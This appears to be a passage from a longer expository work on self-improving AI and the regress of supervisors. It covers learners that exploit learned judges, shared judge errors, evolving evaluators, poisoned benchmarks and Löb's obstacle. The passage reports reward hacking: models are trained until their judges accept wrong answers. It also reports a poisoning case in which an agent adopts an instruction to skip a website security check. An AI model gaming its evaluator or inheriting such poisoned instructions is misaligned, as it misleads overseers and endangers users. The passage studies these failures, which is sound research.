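More varied data cannot help if the learner's training changes what the data mean. This can happen when the supervisor relies on a learned judge, such as a language model that grades answers. The argument that the learner will come to exploit the judge's errors has five premises:

1. The judge accepts some wrong answers.
2. The learner's reward depends on the verdict, whether or not the answer is right.
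3. The learner sometimes produces wrong answers that the judge accepts.
4. For some questions, these are easier for the learner to produce than right answers.
5. Training makes rewarded answers more likely.

If all five premises hold, training will increase the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the score will rise faster than the quality. The first is true of any judge without a guarantee of soundness, and the second and fifth describe how such training works. The third and fourth depend on the task. A learner that is nearly always right produces few wrong answers for the judge to reward.

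Zhou (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question, acted as the judge of those answers without seeing the solution, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Zhou also checked the model's final answers against the known solutions, but did not use the results in training. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

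In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate hardly changed, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

If A is the learner's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers it rejects, then

pass rate − A = (1 − A)F − AM

The overestimate therefore cannot exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84 per cent accuracy on a related set of questions, and the overestimate after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks the learner does badly, which are also the tasks where a designer most wants improvement.

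Exploitation is also less certain than the argument implies. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma model as both learner and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A natural safeguard is to ask more judges, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhou had models from two other families, Llama and Gemma, grade the Qwen model's answers, and formed a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The last column of the table follows from the error rates in one of Zhou's runs, if 20 per cent of the answers are correct:

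| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's own judge, before training | 96% | 65% | 27% |
| Learner's own judge, after training | 97% | 91% | 21% |
| Panel of three, before training | 75% | 44% | 30% |
| Panel of three, after training | 64% | 55% | 22% |

After training, unanimous approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 20 to just 22 per cent.

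The panel failed for two reasons. First, the judges already shared many errors before training. The panel accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers at that point, but would have accepted only 24 per cent if the judges had made their mistakes independently. Second, training raised the error rates of all three judges, although the learner had trained against only one of them. At these higher rates, even a panel of independent judges would have accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers.

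Training against the whole panel led to more wrong answers being accepted. The panel accepted 73 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent, and a larger Qwen model outside the panel accepted 85 per cent, up from 56 per cent.

Shared errors also distort audits. In the run behind the table, accuracy did not improve, but the pass rate rose by about 20 points when judged by the learner's own judge, 15 by the larger Qwen model, 12 by Gemma and 5 by Llama. A researcher who used Gemma as an outside examiner would have reported a false 12-point improvement.

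Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, put this in a formula:

audited gain − true gain = λ × (rise in the training judge's bias)

Here λ measures how much of the training judge's bias the auditor shares. It is 0 for an auditor with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. In Zhou's run it was roughly 0.75 for the larger Qwen model, 0.6 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama. Calculating these values required the known solutions, because estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's.

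### A judge that answers first

Zhou found that a judge could be much more independent if it worked out its own answer before considering the learner's. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its own error rate, about 7 per cent here, limits how many wrong answers it can accept. On the full test set, the Qwen judge accepted 97 per cent of right answers and about 1 per cent of wrong ones. An accepted answer was about 95 per cent likely to be right.

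When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the solution and reject if unsure, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer first, even with the learner's answer still in view.

When the independent judge provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This kept wrong answers from inflating the score, but the learner's accuracy still did not rise.

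The result depends on a judge that is much better at the task than the learner. The judge, which could reason before answering, solved 93 per cent of the problems, while the learner, which could not, solved 20 per cent. On programming problems, Zhou picked the answer the judge rated highest out of 16 attempts and compared the judge's approval with the results of running the code. When judges wrote their own solutions first, a larger judge's overestimate fell from 38 points to 23, but a small judge's overestimate rose from 59 to 64 because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out most essays and research papers.

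Outside measurements remove the need for a judge that can solve the task. Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, much as counting the cases leaving the warehouse showed that the wholesaler's order system was wrong. But these measurements cover only what the tests or the count include. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows the danger of relying on them. Poisoned benchmark tasks led the upper level of an agent to add a standing instruction to skip the security check on a website's identity. Later versions of the agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

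### What self-improvement studies check

The audit by Chen and colleagues examined how often researchers use such safeguards. They searched for preprints on recursive self-improvement up to October 2026 and found 90 experimental studies that applied the term to their own system:

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 |
| Evaluation on tasks never used to select a version | 54 of 90 |
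| Comparison with another method given the same budget | 33 of 90 |
| At least two complete runs, each audited | 20 of 90 |
| Old and new improvement methods compared from the same start with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better method |

The true figures may be less favourable. A language model did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the self-described studies in that sample, 45 per cent used tasks that had played no part in selection and 14 per cent audited repeated runs.

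Testing on tasks that were not used to select revisions protects against the optimiser's curse. Suppose a system tries 99 revisions, none of which helps, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, it will accept about four revisions on average. A list of accepted revisions is therefore not evidence of progress. Scores on new tasks would reveal the false gain, unless the evaluator producing them had the same bias as the one used for selection.

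Better results from a later round do not show that the improvement method got better, because the agent it works on changes too. Suppose any method adds 10 points to agent A and 80 to agent B. If the old method were applied to A and the new one to B, the new method would look far better even though the two are equally good.

Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which applies the original and updated methods to copies of the same agent with the same budget. They cite one system, MetaRSI, whose updated method added 7.2 points in such a test, compared with 4.9 for the original. Most studies that claimed a better method made a weaker comparison or none. The MetaSkill-Evolve experiment was also weaker than a swap test because it compared a fixed meta-skill with an evolving one over whole runs, and the two runs soon had different agents to improve.

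### Retraining the judge

Some designers respond to the argument about exploitation by retraining the judge along with the learner. Each time the learner finds an error that the judge accepts, the next judge can learn to reject it, which gradually removes the argument's first premise. But this requires some way to recognise the error. If the old judge supplies the labels, the new one will learn to accept the same wrong answers.

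Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, take the labels from outside. Their system evolves the code and instructions of task agents and evaluators together, in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents that need a judge.
2. Meanwhile, the system creates new evaluators and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
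3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if a cautious estimate of its score is higher than the current evaluator's.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different judges are not comparable.

Freezing the evaluator gives the agents a steady target within each epoch, much as timescale separation does. Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of never replacing the reviewer in a system that writes and reviews scientific papers. By the end, the fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although human reviewers had accepted only half of the papers in the anchor. It was 78 per cent accurate on the anchor, compared with 91 per cent for the reviewer from a run with replacement.

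The main coding result is harder to attribute to better judging. On the benchmark DeepSWE, the new system's best coder passed 82.1 per cent of the 28 test tasks and a search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The winning coder appeared after only three of the search's 11 reviewer replacements, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the failing programs it saw. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that those reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Evolving a reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83 per cent of the accepted code changes either affected code that the coder and reviewer shared or altered both roles.

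The last reviewer rejected more bad work than earlier reviewers did, but also more good work. Among programs that both it and earlier reviewers judged, it accepted 19 per cent of those that failed their tests, down from 85 per cent, and 47 per cent of those that passed, down from 89 per cent.

An anchor of human papers may not contain the faults that an AI writer learns to produce. Iacob and colleagues therefore added a pool of AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search had accepted 45 per cent of human papers and between 64 and 86 per cent of AI papers, depending on the writer. With the pool, the search selected a reviewer that accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, 4 points lower than that of the reviewer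 it replaced. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two groups were equally good, and no human experts assessed the AI papers.

### The return of the moving target

Retraining the judge restores the feedback between levels that can cause oscillation. Suppose the judge reviews papers, which can overstate their results or offer thin evidence. A reviewer that concentrates on overstatement pushes the writer towards thin evidence. The next reviewer learns to look for thin evidence and pays less attention to overstatement, so overstatement becomes easier to get away with again. Although each new reviewer is better at judging the latest papers, the writer and reviewer can keep repeating this cycle.

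Let w measure how much the writer favours overstatement over thin evidence, and r how much the reviewer concentrates on overstatement. Negative values mean the opposite. A simple model of one round of training is

w' = w − ar

r' = r + bw

The eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(ab), so the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + ab) every round. With a and b both at 0.2, a cycle takes about 32 rounds, and the swings grow by about 87 per cent per cycle until one side reaches its limit. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it.

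A fixed set of test papers with both kinds of fault can damp the cycle. If it pulls the reviewer back towards even attention by a fraction d each round, the second equation becomes

r' = (1 − d)r + bw

and the factor becomes √(1 − d + ab). The swings now shrink if d is larger than ab, which is 0.04 here. With d at 0.1, each cycle is about 38 per cent as large as the one before.

The Red Queen system has a stronger guarantee when it uses only the fixed anchor and compares scores exactly. Every replacement must then raise the score by at least one item, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted items allows at most 100 replacements, and no displaced evaluator can return.

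Adding the pool removes that guarantee. The score is then half the accuracy on good anchor examples, a quarter the accuracy on bad ones, and a quarter the share of the pool that the evaluator rejects. Each time the system replaces an evaluator, it rebuilds the pool from what the old evaluator had accepted, so older faults can drop out. An evaluator that rejects the whole pool gains 12.5 points over a rival that rejects half, so it could be 24 points less accurate on good examples and still win.

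The DeepSWE search suggests that such returns happen. Its 11 replacements involved only eight different reviewers, so some displaced reviewers must have come back. The coder and the reviewer may have been cycling, but the system estimates its scores from limited samples, so it could also have switched by chance. Testing old and new reviewers on every earlier pool would help separate these explanations, because in a cycle the newest reviewer would do well on recent papers but repeatedly fail on older ones.

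Keeping the old pools as permanent tests would also make cycling less likely, but running the tests would take more and more resources, and they would still contain only faults that someone had already found. The anchor has a similar limit, as Iacob and colleagues point out. The evaluators can drift if it is weak or biased, and even a good anchor keeps them accurate only by its own standard.

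## What checks the highest level

The human-labelled papers that anchored the Red Queen reviewers could be mislabelled, and a designer who wanted to check them would need another judge. Any hierarchy of learners has this problem. The wholesaler's forecaster needs a supervisor because it may learn too fast, overstate its confidence or trust bad figures, but the supervisor can have the same faults, and so can any supervisor above it.

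### The regress of supervisors

The argument has three premises:

1. Any process that learns, or that follows a rule somebody chose, may be badly calibrated.
2. Nobody has good reason to rely on such a process until something has checked it.
3. A check gives good reason only if the process doing the checking is reliable.

If all three hold, the chain of supervisors must go on forever, end at a process that nothing has checked, or loop back so that processes check one another. Nobody can build an endless chain, and even a short one learns slowly because each supervisor has to change more slowly than the process below it.

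*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes each agent by the differences it can perceive, and calls one agent sharper than another if it perceives finer differences. If the world has finitely many states, a chain of ever sharper evaluators reaches the top in a finite number of steps. According to the paper, the real difficulty is that nobody can certify that a given evaluator is at the top, because a less sharp agent would have to do the certifying.

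Suppose two olive oils taste the same to the wholesaler, but a professional taster reliably tells them apart. The wholesaler learns that the taster perceives a difference, but not whether the taster is right about which oil is better. The argument concerns only what agents can establish, so one oil may well be better even if nobody in the chain can prove it.

In practice, designers accept a weaker safeguard than certification. They try to stop adding supervisors at a level where an unchecked fault would do little harm or would soon become obvious.

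### Stopping at a fixed rule or a person

The loops usually end in a rule that the system cannot change, with people watching the results. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that this arrangement cannot sustain improvement for long. They use "metacognition", a psychology term for thinking about one's own thinking, to mean any process that monitors and regulates learning. They call it extrinsic if people designed it in advance, and intrinsic if the agent judges its own progress and changes how it learns.

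A fixed supervisor can fail when the tasks change. One example is STaR, a method in which a language model attempts problems with known answers and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This works for reasoning problems but may fail for a skill such as fine motor control, which has no list of answers. Similarly, the wholesaler's supervisor could start raising the learning rate for no good reason once the business added a seasonal product.

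The agent can also outgrow its supervisor. Liu and van der Schaar cite a finding by Song and colleagues that fixed self-improvement loops become less effective once a model's ability to solve problems outpaces its ability to evaluate its solutions. Similarly, a marking scheme that can rank weak essays may not separate good ones from excellent ones.

Liu and van der Schaar's evidence that intrinsic supervision works better is thin, since it comes from case studies of three earlier agents with very different purposes. The most relevant is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft and chooses its next task according to what it can already do. It outperformed a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But Voyager's method of learning new skills is fixed, so this result supports letting an agent choose what to practise and provides little evidence about letting it change how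 it learns. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic studies.

A fixed reference makes progress measurable. Pu and colleagues point out that when a system also revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may only reflect a change in what the score measures. Even an inaccurate reference can support comparisons if it stays fixed, just as a ruler that is a centimetre short still shows which of two planks is longer.

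A fixed reference stops working like a ruler once a learner trains on its measurements. When Zhou's language model trained on its judge's verdicts, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. A fixed reference is therefore most useful as a final test that is not used in training.

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a language model proposes rules for a robot agent, guided by a text on how to analyse failures and write rules. A second process rewrites that text based on the results of earlier proposals. A gate rejects any new text that contains numbers, task names or instructions to weaken a check, or that mentions the held-out tests. The outer loop, the evaluator and the final test set stay fixed. The rewriting process has access to the validation results used to choose which text to keep, so only the final test can show whether its changes help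 on tasks it has not adapted to.

Liu and van der Schaar also want to keep people involved. They warn that an agent left to supervise itself could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, while continuous human monitoring would slow progress. They suggest sharing the work. For example, people could set goals and limits while the agent manages its own learning, or they could hand over control gradually as the agent becomes more trustworthy. But a gradual handover requires somebody to judge when the agent is ready, which brings back the original problem. Making a rule or a person the final supervisor doesn't show that the rule or person is sound. A fixed rule at least doesn't drift, so outsiders know where to look for its faults.

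### Stopping at reality

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a top level that nobody has to calibrate. Many systems contain a fast, efficient inner learner that may be pursuing the wrong thing, and a slow, crude outer process that acts on real outcomes such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive success. Evolution shaped the human brain but plays no part in a person's daily decisions, which the brain makes by much faster methods. Similarly, a firm plans its deliveries, and the market determines whether the firm survives.

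The wholesaler's forecaster, supervisor and judges could all give good scores while the business ran out of money. Bankruptcy would expose the failure without another evaluator. Branwen sees value in a crude outer test like this even where planning does better in the short run, because a fast planner can have any amount of bias.

But such a test provides very little information. Branwen imagines running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner would get a single bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and could not tell whether the accountant, the location or bad luck was to blame.

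Learning from whether firms fail requires observing many of them. Suppose a firm with a good supervisor has a 40 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and a firm with a bad one has a 50 per cent chance. A researcher would need about 385 firms of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 350 of the 770 firms would fail during the study.

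Selection also requires copying. Branwen points out that firms vary and fail but cannot reliably reproduce what made them successful, so selection does little to improve them. Software can be copied exactly, so an outer test is more useful for AI agents than for firms. A laboratory can run a thousand variants in a simulation, delete the failures and copy the rest.

Outside a simulation, some failures leave nobody to learn from them. Suppose the wholesaler's program has a fault that would ruin the business in one year out of a hundred. The business has an 82 per cent chance of running for 20 years without any sign of the fault, and the first sign would be its ruin. Other wholesalers could learn from the failure unless they all ran the same program and failed together. When a failure would affect everyone at once, designers have to rely on an inner learner to predict it, and then something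 has to check that learner.

An outer test also settles only what it measures. Bankruptcy leaves no doubt that a firm has run out of money, so the regress ends for that question. But a firm with a monopoly can survive even if it serves its customers badly, so somebody still has to decide whether survival is the right test.

### Learning at every level at once

In *Learning Normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes a system in which every level is supervised. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what people "should" do. His main example is language, which children learn from adults who make mistakes, rules that have exceptions and corrections that are sometimes wrong. None of these sources fully defines correct usage, yet nearly everyone learns it.

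Demski finds the regress in attempts to give a machine the right goals. If designers write the goals down, a powerful optimiser can exploit any mistake in the wording. If the machine learns the goals from people, the designers must specify how it should learn. If it also learns how to learn, they must specify how it should do that. Each step helps, because even approximate guidance at a higher level is useful, but it also leaves a new specification that may be wrong. Demski wants a single learner to handle all the levels, however many there are.

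Such a learner would need these properties, among others:

- It treats no loss function as perfect, at any level.
- It can reinterpret feedback. It might learn that a person's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad.
- It accepts feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself, and no part of it is exempt.
- It shares what it learns between levels, because it could never learn infinitely many levels separately. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost every level.

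Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that if we added a supervisor to adjust a learner based on people's feedback about its reasoning, the supervisor itself would have no oversight.

The learner must also generalise from comments about its reasoning, which ordinary Bayesian learning does not do. Suppose it gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to three hypotheses, and the first two share a hidden fault. If a person finds the fault in the first hypothesis and deletes that hypothesis, the learner rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The second hypothesis's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.25, although the discovery should have made that hypothesis more suspect.

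### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt to meet these requirements uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer needs a value function that scores options, a "safe" distribution that rarely produces disastrous ones, and a fraction q. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the safe distribution. If disasters have probability c in the safe distribution, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most c/q, a limit reached when every disastrous option scores in the top fraction. If one order in 10,000 would ruin the wholesaler, picking from the top 1 per cent carries a risk of at most 1 in 100.

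To use this at every level, Demski combines a value function, a safe distribution, a fraction and an answer to the user's question into a single object. The scheme has five steps:

1. Draw three objects from a starting distribution.
2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third.
3. Quantilize with these to produce a new object.
4. Repeat the process with the new objects, round after round, until another round no longer changes their distribution.
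5. Draw an object from this final distribution and use its answer.

The final distribution is a fixed point, so it replaces an infinite hierarchy: another level of learning to learn would change nothing. The system converts feedback about any level into feedback about the objects, which it uses to revise which starting distributions it favours. This would require enormous computation. Each object needs three from the round before, so ten rounds require 59,049 starting objects, and the system has to run the whole tree many times to evaluate one starting distribution.

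Demski says that the scheme fails two of his requirements. One is that feedback be open to reinterpretation. The system turns each comment into an update that it cannot revise when it learns more about what people mean.

The scheme also evaluates the starting distribution only by its results, so part of the process gets no direct feedback. Harmful objects at the start could select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear. People inspecting the final distribution would not find the original harmful objects. People could delete harmful objects from the starting distribution, but the system would not learn to avoid similar ones.

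*Recursive Quantilizers II* revises the scheme to fix both faults. The objects are now question-answering systems. Each round draws two of them independently and asks one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution, so no system evaluates itself. People supply the first safe distribution and a first value function that takes all their recorded feedback literally, including comments on how systems reason. Later rounds use value functions proposed by the systems, which should interpret the same feedback with a better understanding of what people meant. To reduce computation, designers would train a model that takes less compute to run to imitate each round's results before starting the next.

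Ideally, people would give all their feedback before the first round. In practice they will have more to say later, and a system that has already been through several rounds may ignore them because it is sure they are mistaken. Demski suggests that designers often restart the process with all the feedback included, at least early in training.

### Why the starting point matters

Demski came to doubt that quantilizers were the right foundation, partly because their guarantee weakens with every round. Suppose disasters have a probability of one in a million in the first safe distribution, and each round picks from the top tenth. The upper bound on the probability of disaster rises tenfold per round, so after six rounds it is 1 and guarantees nothing. The added risks might shrink fast enough to keep the total small if each round became much better at recognising disasters, but Demski has no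 argument that they would.

Mistakes can also spread from round to round, because one sufficiently bad input spoils the result. If 1 per cent of the systems are bad at first and nothing corrects them, about 2 per cent are bad after one round and 47 per cent after six.

The scheme needs to start inside what Demski calls a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which each round improves on the last. A simpler rule shows why. Suppose each new judge adopts the majority view of three judges drawn at random from the previous generation, and is bad if at least two of them are. If 40 per cent of the judges are bad at the start, fewer than 1 per cent are bad after six generations, but if 60 per cent are bad at the start, more than 99 per cent are. Having all good judges and having all bad judges are both stable fixed points, so reaching a fixed point does not show that the judges are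 good.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raise a similar objection in their review of *Learning Normativity*. A level that accepts feedback about itself would stop the regress, but what it concludes would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and different self-examining processes might reach different conclusions. Demski's scheme therefore moves the problem from the top of the hierarchy to the starting point, because somebody has to judge whether those assumptions are good enough.

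Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people can provide the feedback such a system needs. He thinks people reasoning about abstract levels often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The wholesaler can see that a forecast was bad, and perhaps that the forecaster reacts too slowly, but might have no useful feedback on how a supervisor's supervisor should weigh evidence.

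Demski replies that the system must be able to accept feedback at any level but does not need it at every level. A single compact system has to answer questions about all the levels, so a correction at one should also change its answers at others. Shah would accept a fixed way of interpreting feedback and replace it when it stopped working, whereas Demski expects any fixed interpretation to break down once the system is powerful enough. The disagreement depends largely on whether people would notice the breakdown in time to correct it. Demski has continued the project in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, which includes the later post *Complete Feedback*.

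### Letting the system edit its own improvement procedure

Researchers have built a more limited kind of self-supervision. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding another supervisor above a fixed one only moves the limitations up a level. Its system instead combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies programs, in one editable program called a hyperagent. The meta agent can rewrite any part of this program, including itself, but the underlying language model does not change.

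The search starts with one simple hyperagent. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring hyperagents that score well and have few working children. The parent produces a modified copy of itself, which the system tests and adds to the archive. Keeping old versions lets the search return to them when recent changes don't help.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 rounds, on two kinds of task. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making it walk, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The main comparison was with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which agents rewrite their own code but a fixed procedure tells them what to improve. The table shows median scores on the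 final tests:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. If a conference accepted half the papers, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The zero for the fixed meta agent may likewise mean that it usually failed to find the right format.

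The comparison with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is more informative. Neither difference between it and hyperagents was statistically significant, so letting the system edit its improvement procedure worked about as well as having people redesign it for each kind of task. On a coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was originally designed for coding, improved from 0.142 to 0.307.

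Another experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, then gave them 50 rounds to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved meta agents raised its score by 0.62, while the original meta agent had a median gain of zero. Both started with the same task agent and had the same number of rounds, so the comparison resembles a swap test and is the paper's best evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better.

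However, the mathematics grader also started at zero because of its answer format, so much of the evolved meta agents' advantage may have come from fixing the format. The advantage also faded in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, searches that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and searches from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

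The evolved hyperagents had added records of past scores and a memory for their conclusions. One hyperagent kept notes on revisions to the paper reviewer. An early version accepted 25 per cent of papers, which was too harsh, and a later one accepted 53 per cent. After a further revision, the reviewer accepted 94 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 61 to 52 per cent. The hyperagent noted that this was an over-correction and set a target between the extremes. Such a memory might help damp oscillation, but one example is not enough to show that it did.

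*Dalek* (2026) cites a result in which automatic revision of an agent's harness did not consistently beat spending more computing on each task, given the same budget for feedback and computing. The gains also carried over poorly to new tasks. The paper describes a different way to limit the number of levels, in which a system called Metaⁿ applies one fixed improvement operation recursively to changing inputs and convergence determines the depth. Convergence alone would not show that the result was good, just as agreement among a majority of judges would not.

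Hyperagents do not remove the regress, because they cannot change the tasks or how the system scores them. In the main experiments they could not change how it picked parents either. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable. The chain therefore still ends at a fixed evaluator, and Chen and colleagues argue that the evaluator's quality limits how far the system can improve. Contaminated feedback is a danger here too, since Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that used Hyperagents with poisoned benchmark tasks.

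### When moving the regress helps

Of these answers, only an outer test removes the regress, and only for the outcome it measures. Moving the regress can still be worthwhile if a fault in the new place would do less harm or be easier to find. Gibbs and Candès benefited from adding a level to their interval supervisor because the new level's settings needed no retuning across their tests, whereas Sutton's IDBD replaced one sensitive setting with another.

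A designer can test how much the top level matters by giving it a wrong setting and measuring how much worse the base learner performs. If even a tenfold error makes little difference, adding another supervisor to tune that setting would help little. This test would not reveal a fault shared by every level, such as the cases missing from the wholesaler's records.

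## Whether an agent can trust its own later reasoning

Most of the self-improving agents above judged a new version by its results, but sometimes an agent has to decide before it has any, for example because a bad version could do lasting harm. The wholesaler's ordering program might consider replacing itself with a version that compares more plans and looks further ahead. It cannot predict every order the new version would place, because if it could, it would gain little by switching. The agent therefore has to base its trust in a successor on the successor's general properties, without predicting each decision. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this requirement the "Vingean principle" in *Understanding Trust*.

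The question of whether an agent can trust its later reasoning arises even if that reasoning never changes. An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its way of reasoning after examining it. An agent that could not approve an exact copy of itself would not be reflectively stable.

### A machine that waits for proof

Schmidhuber, whose success-story algorithm undid changes that had not helped, later proposed a stricter rule. *Gödel Machines* describes a program in which one part works on the task and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the whole initial program and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. As soon as the machine proves that a rewrite is useful, it carries out the rewrite, which can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

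When a machine rewrites its own code, a rewrite counts as useful only if it is better than continuing to search for others. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) therefore describes every such rewrite as globally optimal. A proof that a rewrite is useful would also have to cover its effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no supervisor above it.

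But this optimality is relative to the axioms. If they misdescribe the hardware, the machine's proofs may not apply to the computer it runs on, much as the stability proofs for early adaptive controllers applied to a simplified plant. The machine also never makes a change that it cannot prove beneficial, even if the change would help. Some changes are easy to justify, such as a faster sorting routine with the same output. A new proof searcher is harder to justify because its value depends on whether its future conclusions will be true.

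### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that can describe its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write T ⊢ X for "T proves X", and □X for the same claim expressed inside T. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists among the pitfalls for logical agents, is

if T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X

In words, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when it can prove X anyway. The proof relies on three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

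- Necessitation: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- Axiom K: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Axiom 4: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Assume that T proves □X → X. Then:

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → X).
2. Necessitation and two uses of axiom K turn this into □L → (□□L → □X).
3. Axiom 4 supplies □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □X.
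4. By the assumption, T therefore proves □L → X.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By necessitation T proves □L, and step 4 then gives X.

If X is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same result affects many standard models of rational agents. Logics of knowledge usually include the axiom □X → X (whatever an agent knows is true). If the agent can also form sentences like L, Löb's theorem makes every X provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds this inconsistency in several logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers commonly use, and proposes two that avoid it.

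### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose that the wholesaler's present program and the proposed version both reason in T, and that both place an order only after proving that it stays within the budget. The obstacle follows in five steps:

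1. The present program approves the new version only if it can prove that every order the new version places will stay within the budget.
2. It cannot list those orders in advance. It knows only that the new version will have a proof in T for each one.
3. To conclude that the orders really stay within the budget, it needs T to prove □X → X for every statement X of the form "this order stays within the budget".
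4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every such X, even for an order of a million cases.
5. T can also prove that an order of a million cases breaks the budget, so T would be inconsistent.

If T is consistent, the present program therefore cannot approve the new version on this ground. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot affirm that its existing reasoning is sound either.

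The argument rules out one reason for approving the successor, but it does not show that the successor is unreliable. If every order had to pass a simple check that adds up its cost, the present program could prove that the check works and approve any new version that keeps the check. This works for budgets because a short calculation settles whether an order is affordable, but it would not work for a goal such as keeping customers satisfied for ten years.

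### Three generations of weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves about orders is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. A program that starts with T₂ can then have these descendants:

| Version | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in | Can prove the consistency of |
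|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ | T₀ and T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | Only a theory weaker than T₀ | Neither |

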